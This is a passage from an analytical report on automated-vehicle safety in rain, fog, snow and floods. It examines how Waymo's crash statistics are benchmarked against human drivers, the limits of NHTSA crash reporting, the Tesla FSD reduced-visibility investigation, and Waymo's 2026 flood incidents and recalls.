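| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury. It gives no separate figure for deaths, because the fleet has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims for Waymo's vehicles with those for human drivers. According to Jang's summary, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) found nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Human drivers would have had roughly 75 and 25 claims over the same distance, so Waymo's rates were 88% and 92% lower. Compared with people driving recent cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Insurance claims do not depend on whether anyone called the police. But these were liability claims,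 so they may not include crashes that were plainly the other driver's fault.

In *Rise of the machines*, an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read company reports of 736 crashes of Level 4 vehicles from 2021 to 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. Over about 50 million miles, the Waymo cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The difference ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 3% more in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes.

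Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, but partly because fewer people were at risk. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, also by Jang, compares the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, so it needs no mileage data and can include every company. Jang used a language model to sort the written reports into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for automated vehicles than for human drivers, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. The study cannot show whether automated vehicles crash less often overall, because a smaller share of one crash type could result from more crashes of another.

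All the crash-rate studies, including the IIHS one, depend on Waymo for the fleet's mileage. Teoh and colleagues explain that they could calculate a rate only for Waymo because other companies publish little or no mileage.

### How researchers build a human benchmark

A fair comparison of automated vehicles with human drivers must use the same definition of a crash for both. Companies have had to report contacts that a human driver would ignore. In 41% of the collisions with vehicles or objects reported on Waymo's website, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

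Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for unreported crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises the rate by 47%. Without this correction, the overall benchmark in the table would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%.

The estimate is a national average for all weather. If people are less willing to wait for the police in a downpour, human drivers' crashes go unreported more often in rain than on dry days, and comparing crash rates in rain would be unfair to the automated cars.

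Comparisons with human drivers can also mislead if they count crashes instead of crashed vehicles. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. A fleet's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so the human rate has to count vehicles too. Waymo gives national figures for 2022 of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the crash figure would set the human benchmark more than 40% too low.

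Researchers then make sure they are comparing crashes on the same types of road. Waymo's cars did not use motorways during the IIHS study, so Teoh and colleagues removed motorway crashes and miles from the figures for human drivers.

Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so the human benchmark for a fleet should reflect where in a city the fleet drives. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) describes a method developed at Waymo that weights the human crash rate in each area by the fleet's share of mileage there. Suppose human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 3 in the suburbs, and do 10% of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.5. The benchmark for a robotaxi fleet that does 60% of its driving downtown should be 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.0.

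This step can greatly change the result. In Phoenix, Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 1.47 times the IIHS figure of 1.33, a ratio almost equal to the correction for unreported crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives most weight to the districts where its cars drive most. That difference probably explains most of the gap, although the two studies also cover different years.

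Time of day is harder to match because the mileage data Waymo normally uses are annual averages. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, added a new source of human mileage data to get around this. Waymo (2026) reports that, in a comparison over 127 million miles matched by place, day and hour, its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Of those avoided crashes, 189 fell between 8 pm and 4 am.

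The RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) collects recommendations for such studies. According to Lin and colleagues, researchers following it should align crash definitions with mileage and account for geography, road type, operating conditions and the ODD. Researchers from both Waymo and IIHS helped write the checklist, which makes their results easier to compare. But if it omits something important, the company's studies and the independent one may omit it too.

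### Crashes in rain, fog and snow

Waymo argues that human data from the same places implicitly account for many driving conditions. Matching by place gives the fleet and the human drivers the same climate, but they may still have driven in different weather, because a fleet can stay in its depot while it rains.

| Study | What the human benchmark matches | Weather |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kusano and colleagues, and Waymo's newer totals | County, road type, area within the city | Climate only, through location |
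| Waymo's hour-matched comparison | Place, day, hour | Not among the factors Waymo lists |
| Di Lillo and colleagues | Postcode, age of vehicle | Not among the factors Jang and Waymo describe |
| Teoh and colleagues | Urban area, year, road type | Counts wet-road crashes, but has no mileage for wet roads |
| *Where ADS Crashes Differ* | Period and type of driving environment | Codes lighting but not weather |

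Waymo says that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own crash figures nor the human benchmark includes any. The fleet's crash record therefore can't be used to judge how safely it would drive in a snowy winter, such as Denver's.

The mileage also comes mainly from dry places. Phoenix and Los Angeles account for 59% of it, while Atlanta, which is much rainier, accounts for 3%. Atlanta's injury rate is based on about seven crashes, too few to show whether rain affected it.

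The IIHS study has the only figures for wet roads. Two of Waymo's 64 crashes (3.1%) happened on wet roads, compared with 4.9% of the human crashes. If Waymo's true share were also 4.9%, there would still be about a 38% chance of seeing two or fewer wet-road crashes among 64, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The share of crashes that happen in a given condition is a poor measure of risk, because it also depends on how much driving is done in that condition. About 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, but robotaxis probably do more of their driving at night than other cars do. In the hour-matched comparison, more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided would have happened in the evening or overnight.

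The wet-road comparison is also uncertain, because it depends on how much of Waymo's driving was on wet roads. Over 50 million miles in all weather, human drivers in these cities would have had about ten wet-road crashes, and Waymo had two. If Waymo's cars did the same share of their driving on wet roads as people did, their wet-road crash rate was about 80% lower. If their share was only a fifth as large, their rate was about the same as people's. Even with equal shares, the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 98% lower, because Waymo had so few crashes.

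### How rain and snow change human risk

The human figures are uncertain for the same reason. Teoh and colleagues had no human mileage by road surface, so their 4.9% cannot be used to work out how much more dangerous a wet road is. The crash rate on wet roads would be about 2.6 times the dry rate if wet roads made up 2% of human driving, but about the same as the dry rate if they made up 5%.

Neumeister and Pape's national figure, that weather plays a part in more than one in five crashes, has the same limitation. It also covers a much wider range of climates than the IIHS comparison, in which Phoenix and Los Angeles account for 84% of the human-driven miles. That probably helps explain why so few of the crashes in the IIHS comparison happened on wet roads.

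Researchers can estimate the effect of rain without knowing the mileage by comparing each rainy hour with a dry hour at the same time on the same weekday, a week earlier or later. If a city has 120 crashes in 100 rainy hours and 80 in the 100 matched dry hours, its crash rate per hour is 50% higher in rain. If traffic is also 10% lighter when it rains, the crash rate per mile is about 67% higher.

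Snow makes this adjustment more important because many people stay at home. If traffic falls by 40% and crashes per hour still rise by 50%, the risk per mile is 2.5 times as high. A developer who used the hourly figure as a benchmark would hold its vehicles to a much stricter standard than the people still driving. Drivers also slow down on snow, so injuries may rise less than minor crashes, and a study should report the two separately.

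### When the fleet stays parked in a storm

Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended its Atlanta service because of floods. As in the earlier example of an ADS that stays parked during cloudbursts, such suspensions make the fleet look safer than it is relative to human drivers, because the human benchmark still includes crashes in those storms.

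The IIHS figures put an upper limit on this bias for wet roads. The most extreme correction removes every human crash that did not happen on a dry road but keeps all the human miles. This lowers the human rate from 4.06 to 3.83 crashes per million miles and Waymo's advantage from 68% to 67%. Parking in storms therefore cannot explain Waymo's good overall record in these cities.

It could explain more in a wetter place. If a quarter of human crashes happened on wet roads, the same correction would reduce the advantage to 58%.

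A serious weakness on wet roads would not be apparent from the overall crash rate. If Waymo had had ten crashes on wet roads instead of two, its overall rate would still have been about 65% below the human rate.

Some crashes caused by stopping in bad weather may be missing from the comparison. Waymo includes a crash if another vehicle hits its stopped car. If a Waymo taxi stops in a foggy lane and two cars collide behind it without touching it, Waymo leaves the crash out, because police data also do not count human-driven vehicles that were not touched. This applies the same rule to both, but it could favour a vehicle that often stops in live lanes.

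### What the federal crash reports record

Most of these studies take their crash counts from reports that companies file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. The reports describe the weather in broad categories such as clear or rain, and the road surface as wet or dry, so a crash in drizzle can look the same as one in a cloudburst. Glare from low sun occurs in clear weather, so a crash it causes may not count as a weather crash. The weather categories also do not show whether there was water on the lidar, which an analyst would need to know.

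The order does not require companies to report mileage, so these reports alone cannot give a crash rate in rain.

The reporting rules have also changed. Until June 2025, companies had to report very minor contacts, and Teoh and colleagues judged that 78% of the crashes they examined were too slight for most people to report to the police. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 set minimum levels of property damage (Waymo, 2025). A company could therefore report far fewer crashes in the winter of 2025–26 than in the previous winter even if its vehicles drove no better. Counting only crashes with injuries or airbag deployments largely avoids this problem, but leaves far fewer crashes to sort by weather.

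Duplicates are common because several companies may have to report the same crash. General Motors, for example, filed a second report for each crash of its subsidiary Cruise. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents.

Companies redacted parts of nearly all the written accounts, and some entirely. Others omit important facts. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found 512 crashes for which the database named a police agency. The written accounts of 237 of these never mentioned the police, so the language model classified them as crashes where nobody would have called the police. An account that does not mention rain is therefore weak evidence that the road was dry.

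Waymo's downloadable crash data includes the day and location of each crash, which NHTSA's files lack. Outsiders could use these to look up the weather, although a date alone does not show whether a shower had ended before the crash. Postcodes are missing for part of 2025 because NHTSA dropped the field in June and restored it in September.

### What a weather-specific study would need

The most important missing data is the fleet's mileage by weather. Waymo's cars record where and when they drive, so the company could match those records with rain gauge and weather radar data and publish the miles driven in each band of rainfall and visibility. It would also need to publish when and where it suspended service, so readers could see which storms the figures leave out.

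Human mileage has to come from the same hours and places as the automated mileage. Waymo's hour-matched benchmark is a good start, but if it gives one average for all Tuesdays at 5 pm, it mixes wet Tuesdays with dry ones. Researchers would need traffic counts for each date, and would have to define heavy rain in the same way for human and automated driving. If they used the cars' sensors for automated driving and police reports for human driving, the crash rates could differ even if both were equally safe.

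Lin and colleagues describe a tension between access to data and independence, because the company with the best data also has an interest in the result. Waymo could give its records to an outside team that had already fixed its weather categories and crash definitions. If these were not fixed in advance, an analyst could try several thresholds for "heavy rain" and publish the most favorable result.

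Without mileage data, researchers could adapt the method that *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses for rear-end crashes, which treats the number of times other drivers hit the automated vehicle as a rough measure of how much it drove. Suppose other vehicles hit a fleet's taxis 190 times on dry roads and 10 times on wet ones, while the taxis hit something 34 times on dry roads and 6 times on wet ones. The ratio of crashes where the taxi hit something to crashes where it was hit rises from 0.18 to 0.60, which suggests that the taxis are more than three times as likely to hit something on a wet road. But human drivers probably hit other cars more often in rain too, which would make the taxis' wet mileage look larger than it was and understate the increase in risk. Waymo's car was the striking vehicle in only 11 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, so this method would need a much longer record.

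Waymo may already have driven enough miles to study ordinary rain. If 2% of its 271.3 million miles were in rain, that is 5.4 million miles, in which human drivers would have about 20 injury crashes even at their all-weather rate. Waymo would have about four if its cars did as well in rain as they do overall. That would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was at least about 50% lower than the human rate. If heavy rain made up 0.1% of the miles, however, human drivers would have about one injury crash over that distance, so even zero Waymo crashes would be almost no evidence of a lower rate.

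## Investigations and recalls

When a fleet has driven too little in bad weather for crash statistics to be useful, an investigator can still examine a single incident to ask which safeguard failed. The weather limit may have been too permissive, the system may not have recognised that it had reached the limit, or it may have recognised the danger and responded badly. Or the company may have told people that the system could handle conditions that it could not.

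Two American cases from 2026 have detailed official records. One concerns driver assistance in Tesla's cars, and the other concerns Waymo's driverless taxis.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that the driver must supervise at all times. Four cars had crashed after entering sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) describes the suspected defect broadly, as a failure of the system's controls to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility.

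NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the analysis covers about 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million, and nine crashes that killed one person and injured another. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

The alleged defect is now more specific. FSD has a degradation detection system, meant to recognise when the cameras can no longer see well enough. NHTSA suspects that it fails to detect this and warn the driver appropriately. The new wording suits a Level 2 system, in which the human is the fallback, but it also sets a lower standard for the car. A timely warning might be enough under the 2026 wording, whereas under the 2024 wording a car that drove too fast into fog might have been defective even if it had warned the driver.

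Tesla developed the degradation detection system when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more such crashes, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

These two failures probably have a common cause. If the monitor estimates visibility from the same camera images that the driving software uses, dust that hides a car may also cause the monitor to register an empty road.

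Tesla began developing an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

NHTSA also cites an April 2025 earnings call in which Tesla claimed that a different remedy, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the problem of glare. This method works from the camera's raw light measurements and could plausibly recover detail that normal image processing loses in bright sun. It could not recover light that fog or dust scatters before it reaches the lens, so it would not address all the conditions under investigation.

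Tesla says publicly that the driver is responsible for supervising. It states in a footnote on its website that FSD does "not make the vehicle autonomous". This defence is partly reasonable, because an attentive driver can usually see fog or dust and take over without an alert.

But other statements by Tesla make drivers less likely to take over in poor visibility. NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026 lists a post by the company claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk, who answered a complaint about fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that FSD "can operate in all conditions". The agency asks Tesla whether each statement is accurate. A driver who believes them has no reason to take over in fog until the system gives an alert, which may come too late. The nine crashes suggest a failure of detection, and the posts suggest that Tesla may also have misdescribed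 the conditions the system can handle.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla to measure

NHTSA's July letter contains 24 numbered requests. In one, the agency asks Tesla for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where the severity of a condition varies, Tesla has to state the visibility or fog density for each distance. NHTSA could use these distances to calculate the highest speed at which a car could stop in time. If Tesla has no such measurements, it has to explain how it expects performance to differ from that in clear conditions, and on what basis.

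NHTSA also asks for the intervals between a visibility hazard coming into view, the system recognising it, the system alerting the driver, and FSD disengaging. The hypothetical example below shows why each interval matters. A car is travelling at 25 m/s on a dry road towards a dust cloud that hides a stopped lorry, and the driver is relying on FSD for a warning.

| Stage | Time | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
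| The dust is in view, but the system has not recognised it | 2.0 s | 50 m |
| The system has recognised the dust, but has not alerted the driver | 1.0 s | 25 m |
| The driver looks up, understands the situation and brakes | 2.0 s | 50 m |
| The car brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² | 4.2 s | 52 m |
| Total | 9.2 s | 177 m |

If the alert came one second before the crash, the lorry would be only 25 metres away, and the driver in this example would hit it before braking. Disengagement can make this worse, because if FSD switched off one second after the alert, the car would travel another 25 metres before the driver took control. The letter therefore also asks whether the car brakes or steers when FSD disengages.

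NHTSA wants to know why Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" warning less noticeable. A 2024 update changed the warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. A silent yellow message is easy to miss, especially for a driver looking away from the screen, but Tesla may have had a sensible reason for the change, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that often sounds needlessly.

The agency has asked Tesla for counts of correct and false detections, the thresholds that trigger an alert, and the amount of fog, glare and dust in the training and test data. It also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. A company that receives many complaints about needless braking and few about undetected fog has an incentive to make the system less sensitive, even if it then misses more hazards.

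In one request, NHTSA asks for tests and correspondence related to an internal Tesla document that the letter calls "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The title is weak evidence of what the document contains, even though it seems to favor radar in the dispute over camera-only systems.

The investigation will probably reveal little about ordinary rain, because NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear for itself. The agency gives general rain and darkness as examples of conditions that wipers and headlights may deal with.

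NHTSA asked Tesla in a letter whether it plans to file a recall for each update related to the alleged defect and, if not, why not. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. In July, the investigation was still open and had not led to a recall. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), citing Reuters, describes an engineering analysis as a required step before a recall.

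A better alert would not help in a car without a driver. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or brake pedal. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla certified the cars under federal safety standards. The inquiry does not concern visibility.

### Waymo and the flooded road in San Antonio

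On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the taxi slowed down but still drove into it. Waymo described the incident in its defect notice to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

The form does not mention that the flood swept the taxi into a creek, as Ferrell (2026) reports in *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*. A passenger could have drowned. This was the second flood incident involving Waymo's taxis in San Antonio within a month, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis*.

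Waymo restricted its fleet the same day, and on 24 April its safety board decided to issue a recall. The recall covers all 3,791 automated driving systems on Waymo vehicles capable of driverless operation. Waymo says the defect is that, on higher-speed roads, the vehicle "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross.

The Waymo taxi detected the water but did not respond properly. On a wet road, a car travelling at 40 mph (18 m/s) can stop in about 49 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s² after a half-second delay. Waymo's report does not give the taxi's distance from the water when it detected it, but a taxi that had already slowed down would have needed less than 49 metres to stop.

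Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank, so outsiders can only guess why its software kept driving. One plausible reason is that stopping in a lane on a fast road is dangerous and most water on roads is shallow. Suppose the software detects possibly impassable water 1,000 times, and the water is truly impassable in ten of those cases. If one stop in 10,000 leads to a collision, stopping every time would cause 0.1 collisions on average. If the taxi loses control in one impassable flood out of ten, driving on every time would cause one accident on average.

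Stopping is ten times safer in this example, but the two choices would be equally safe if the water were impassable only once in 1,000 detections. So a developer has to know how often its flood detector is right before choosing the response. The accidents may also differ in severity, since a flood can carry away a car with people inside. Turning off the road before reaching the water would avoid both risks.

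Waymo's interim remedy left this choice in place and narrowed the ODD, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a taxi might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. Every affected vehicle had the new restrictions by 20 April, before Waymo filed the recall. The company also stopped service in San Antonio, then resumed driving there, at first without customers, according to TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026).

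The recall report defines the defective product as the driving system as it was before the operational changes of 20 April, so the same software counts as having the interim remedy when it runs under tighter weather limits. The weather controls are therefore safety-critical and need the same kind of evidence as the brakes.

Waymo told NHTSA that it was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA acknowledged the recall in a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), and required an amended report describing that remedy.

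### Flooding after the interim remedy

On 20 May, exactly a month after the restrictions took effect, a downpour flooded parts of Atlanta. An empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded road, stopped and became trapped. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, Waymo said the water rose before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before the company's own triggers could take effect.

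The failure here was in detecting the limit. A rule that keeps taxis away from likely floods works only if it is applied early enough. For a taxi that has just begun a 20-minute trip to finish normally, the rule must be applied at least 20 minutes before the water rises. The operator may not have that much warning of a flash flood, so the taxi still has to recognise deep water and respond to it safely.

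Another taxi in the same storm had a passenger, Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Her account in AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes three separate failures on what should have been a 20-minute journey:

- The taxi tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park, until a customer service agent reversed it out.
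- About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped in the water for five to ten minutes, and then drove out by itself.
- Under a bridge, it chose the lane with deeper water while other cars were getting through in the next lane. An agent had to reverse it out again.

The journey took two and a half hours, and she finished it in a car with a human driver. The stop in the car park looks like a failed fallback, because the car park was also flooded. A fallback that is safe in fog can be unsafe in a flood, since car parks and the edges of roads may be lower than the lane. The taxi drove into water at normal speed, which suggests that it had not detected the water, whereas the one in San Antonio had. Confirming this would require the taxi's logs, because a passenger cannot tell whether the software missed the water or misjudged its depth.

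Waymo told the newspaper that only one vehicle in Atlanta needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were temporarily held up. It did not answer a question about how a taxi would respond to a flood from a burst water main. The omission is important because no weather alert would precede such a flood, and limits based on rainfall would not apply.

Waymo suspended service in six cities after that week's storms, as Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports.

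The next documented flood was in San Francisco on 18 November. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, according to an incident registry entry, The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m., when one taxi was already blocking traffic at a flooded intersection and another had broken down elsewhere in the city. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several taxis caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets.

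Reducing the fleet was an improvement on what happened in Atlanta, but it does not make the remaining taxis safer. If a storm traps one taxi in 50, it traps ten from a fleet of 500 and four from a fleet of 200. Either the operator has to take every taxi off the streets before they flood, or the taxis have to be able to handle the water. The recall may not fully give them that ability, because the defect it covers concerns only higher-speed roads. Even if that defect were completely fixed, a taxi could still get stuck at a flooded city intersection.

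Stopping also protects less when many vehicles do it at once. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reports that a system malfunction in April left more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Semafor adds that a power cut in San Francisco in 2025 made Waymo's cars stop in the middle of streets. In each event a single cause affected many cars at once, as a storm does, though neither involved bad weather. A stopped fleet can block roads that ambulances need, even though stopping may be a sound rule for each car.

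### What case reports can establish

One well-documented incident can prove that a failure mode exists, so the developer does not need to wait for a statistically significant number of incidents. If a safety case claims that a taxi will not enter impassable water it has detected, the San Antonio incident refutes that claim, however many floods other taxis have avoided.

Engineers can learn more from an incident when the record of it is better. According to Waymo's report, the taxi's sensors in San Antonio did detect the flood, so better flood detection alone would have been the wrong remedy there. With only a photograph of the taxi in deep water, engineers might have concluded that the sensors had missed it.

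Case reports are poor evidence of how often a failure happens. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week, so the fleet made roughly two million trips between the floods in San Antonio and Atlanta. But almost none of those trips would have involved a flooded road, and nobody has published how many did.

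Even knowing the number of encounters would not help much in estimating the failure rate. If Waymo's taxis met 100 flooded, higher-speed roads in a year and drove into deep water once, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of such failures would run from about 0.025 to 5.6, a more than 200-fold difference. With nine failures, the interval would run from about 4 to 17, roughly a fourfold difference, but only if all the failures had been counted.

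Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. It did not ask for a breakdown by visibility, so Tesla's answer will not provide a crash rate in fog or glare.

Publicity also distorts the record. The most detailed account of the Atlanta flood exists because one of the stranded passengers worked for a newspaper, and a passenger with a different job might not have publicized it. On the other hand, a robotaxi in floodwater is more newsworthy than a private car. The same storm completely submerged several ordinary vehicles in Atlanta, FOX 5 Atlanta reported, so human drivers also misjudged the water or were unable to escape it. These incidents cannot show whether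 Waymo's taxis handle floods better or worse than people do.

### Is it good practice to narrow the ODD after an incident?

An operator has good reasons to narrow the ODD first and repair the software later, since waiting for the repair would expose more passengers to the hazard. Waymo applied its new restrictions within a day, whereas a software change needs development and testing, and a rushed one can create new hazards. ISO 21448 also accepts avoiding a hazard as a countermeasure, as Aurora does with icy roads.

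A critic could reply that Waymo should have set the limit before a taxi ended up in a creek, because flooded roads were a foreseeable hazard. BSI's taxonomy had listed them in 2020, and California's 2023 permit for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot excluded them. Waymo had evidently considered them too, since its software could detect water that might be impassable, but the company lacked an adequate response on faster roads.

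The critic is right that this part of the safety case was incomplete or wrong, but that does not make the narrower ODD a mistake. No safety case is complete, and a developer that never tightened its limits would probably be ignoring evidence. Whether the developer also corrects the claim that failed matters more. In San Antonio, that claim was about how the taxi responds to water it has detected. Restricting where and when the taxi drives makes the bad response less frequent but does not correct it, and a later flood in Atlanta arrived before the restrictions could take effect.

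The comparison with Tesla also supports restricting when and how a system can be used. Tesla could lower FSD's maximum speed when the cameras' view deteriorates, or prevent drivers from engaging it in dense fog. In those conditions, customers would lose a feature they had paid for, and the restriction would still depend on the system detecting the fog. But the driver would no longer be the only protection while Tesla improved the alert.

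Widening the ODD again is the harder decision. Waymo faced this decision on freeways after finding that its taxis might enter closed construction zones and continue at speed. NHTSA records that Waymo's interim remedy was also to restrict where the taxis could drive. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo then updated the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them, and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

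By 21 November, Waymo had issued another recall because its robotaxis had driven into closed freeway lanes, and California had barred them from the state's freeways (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). This suggests that a software update and a few months without a publicised incident are too little evidence for lifting a restriction, although the later failures may have had a different cause and so do not prove that the first remedy was defective. Before Waymo relaxes its flood limits, it should be able to show on a test track that its taxis stop for deep water at every speed the new limits would allow, and that they can find somewhere dry to wait.
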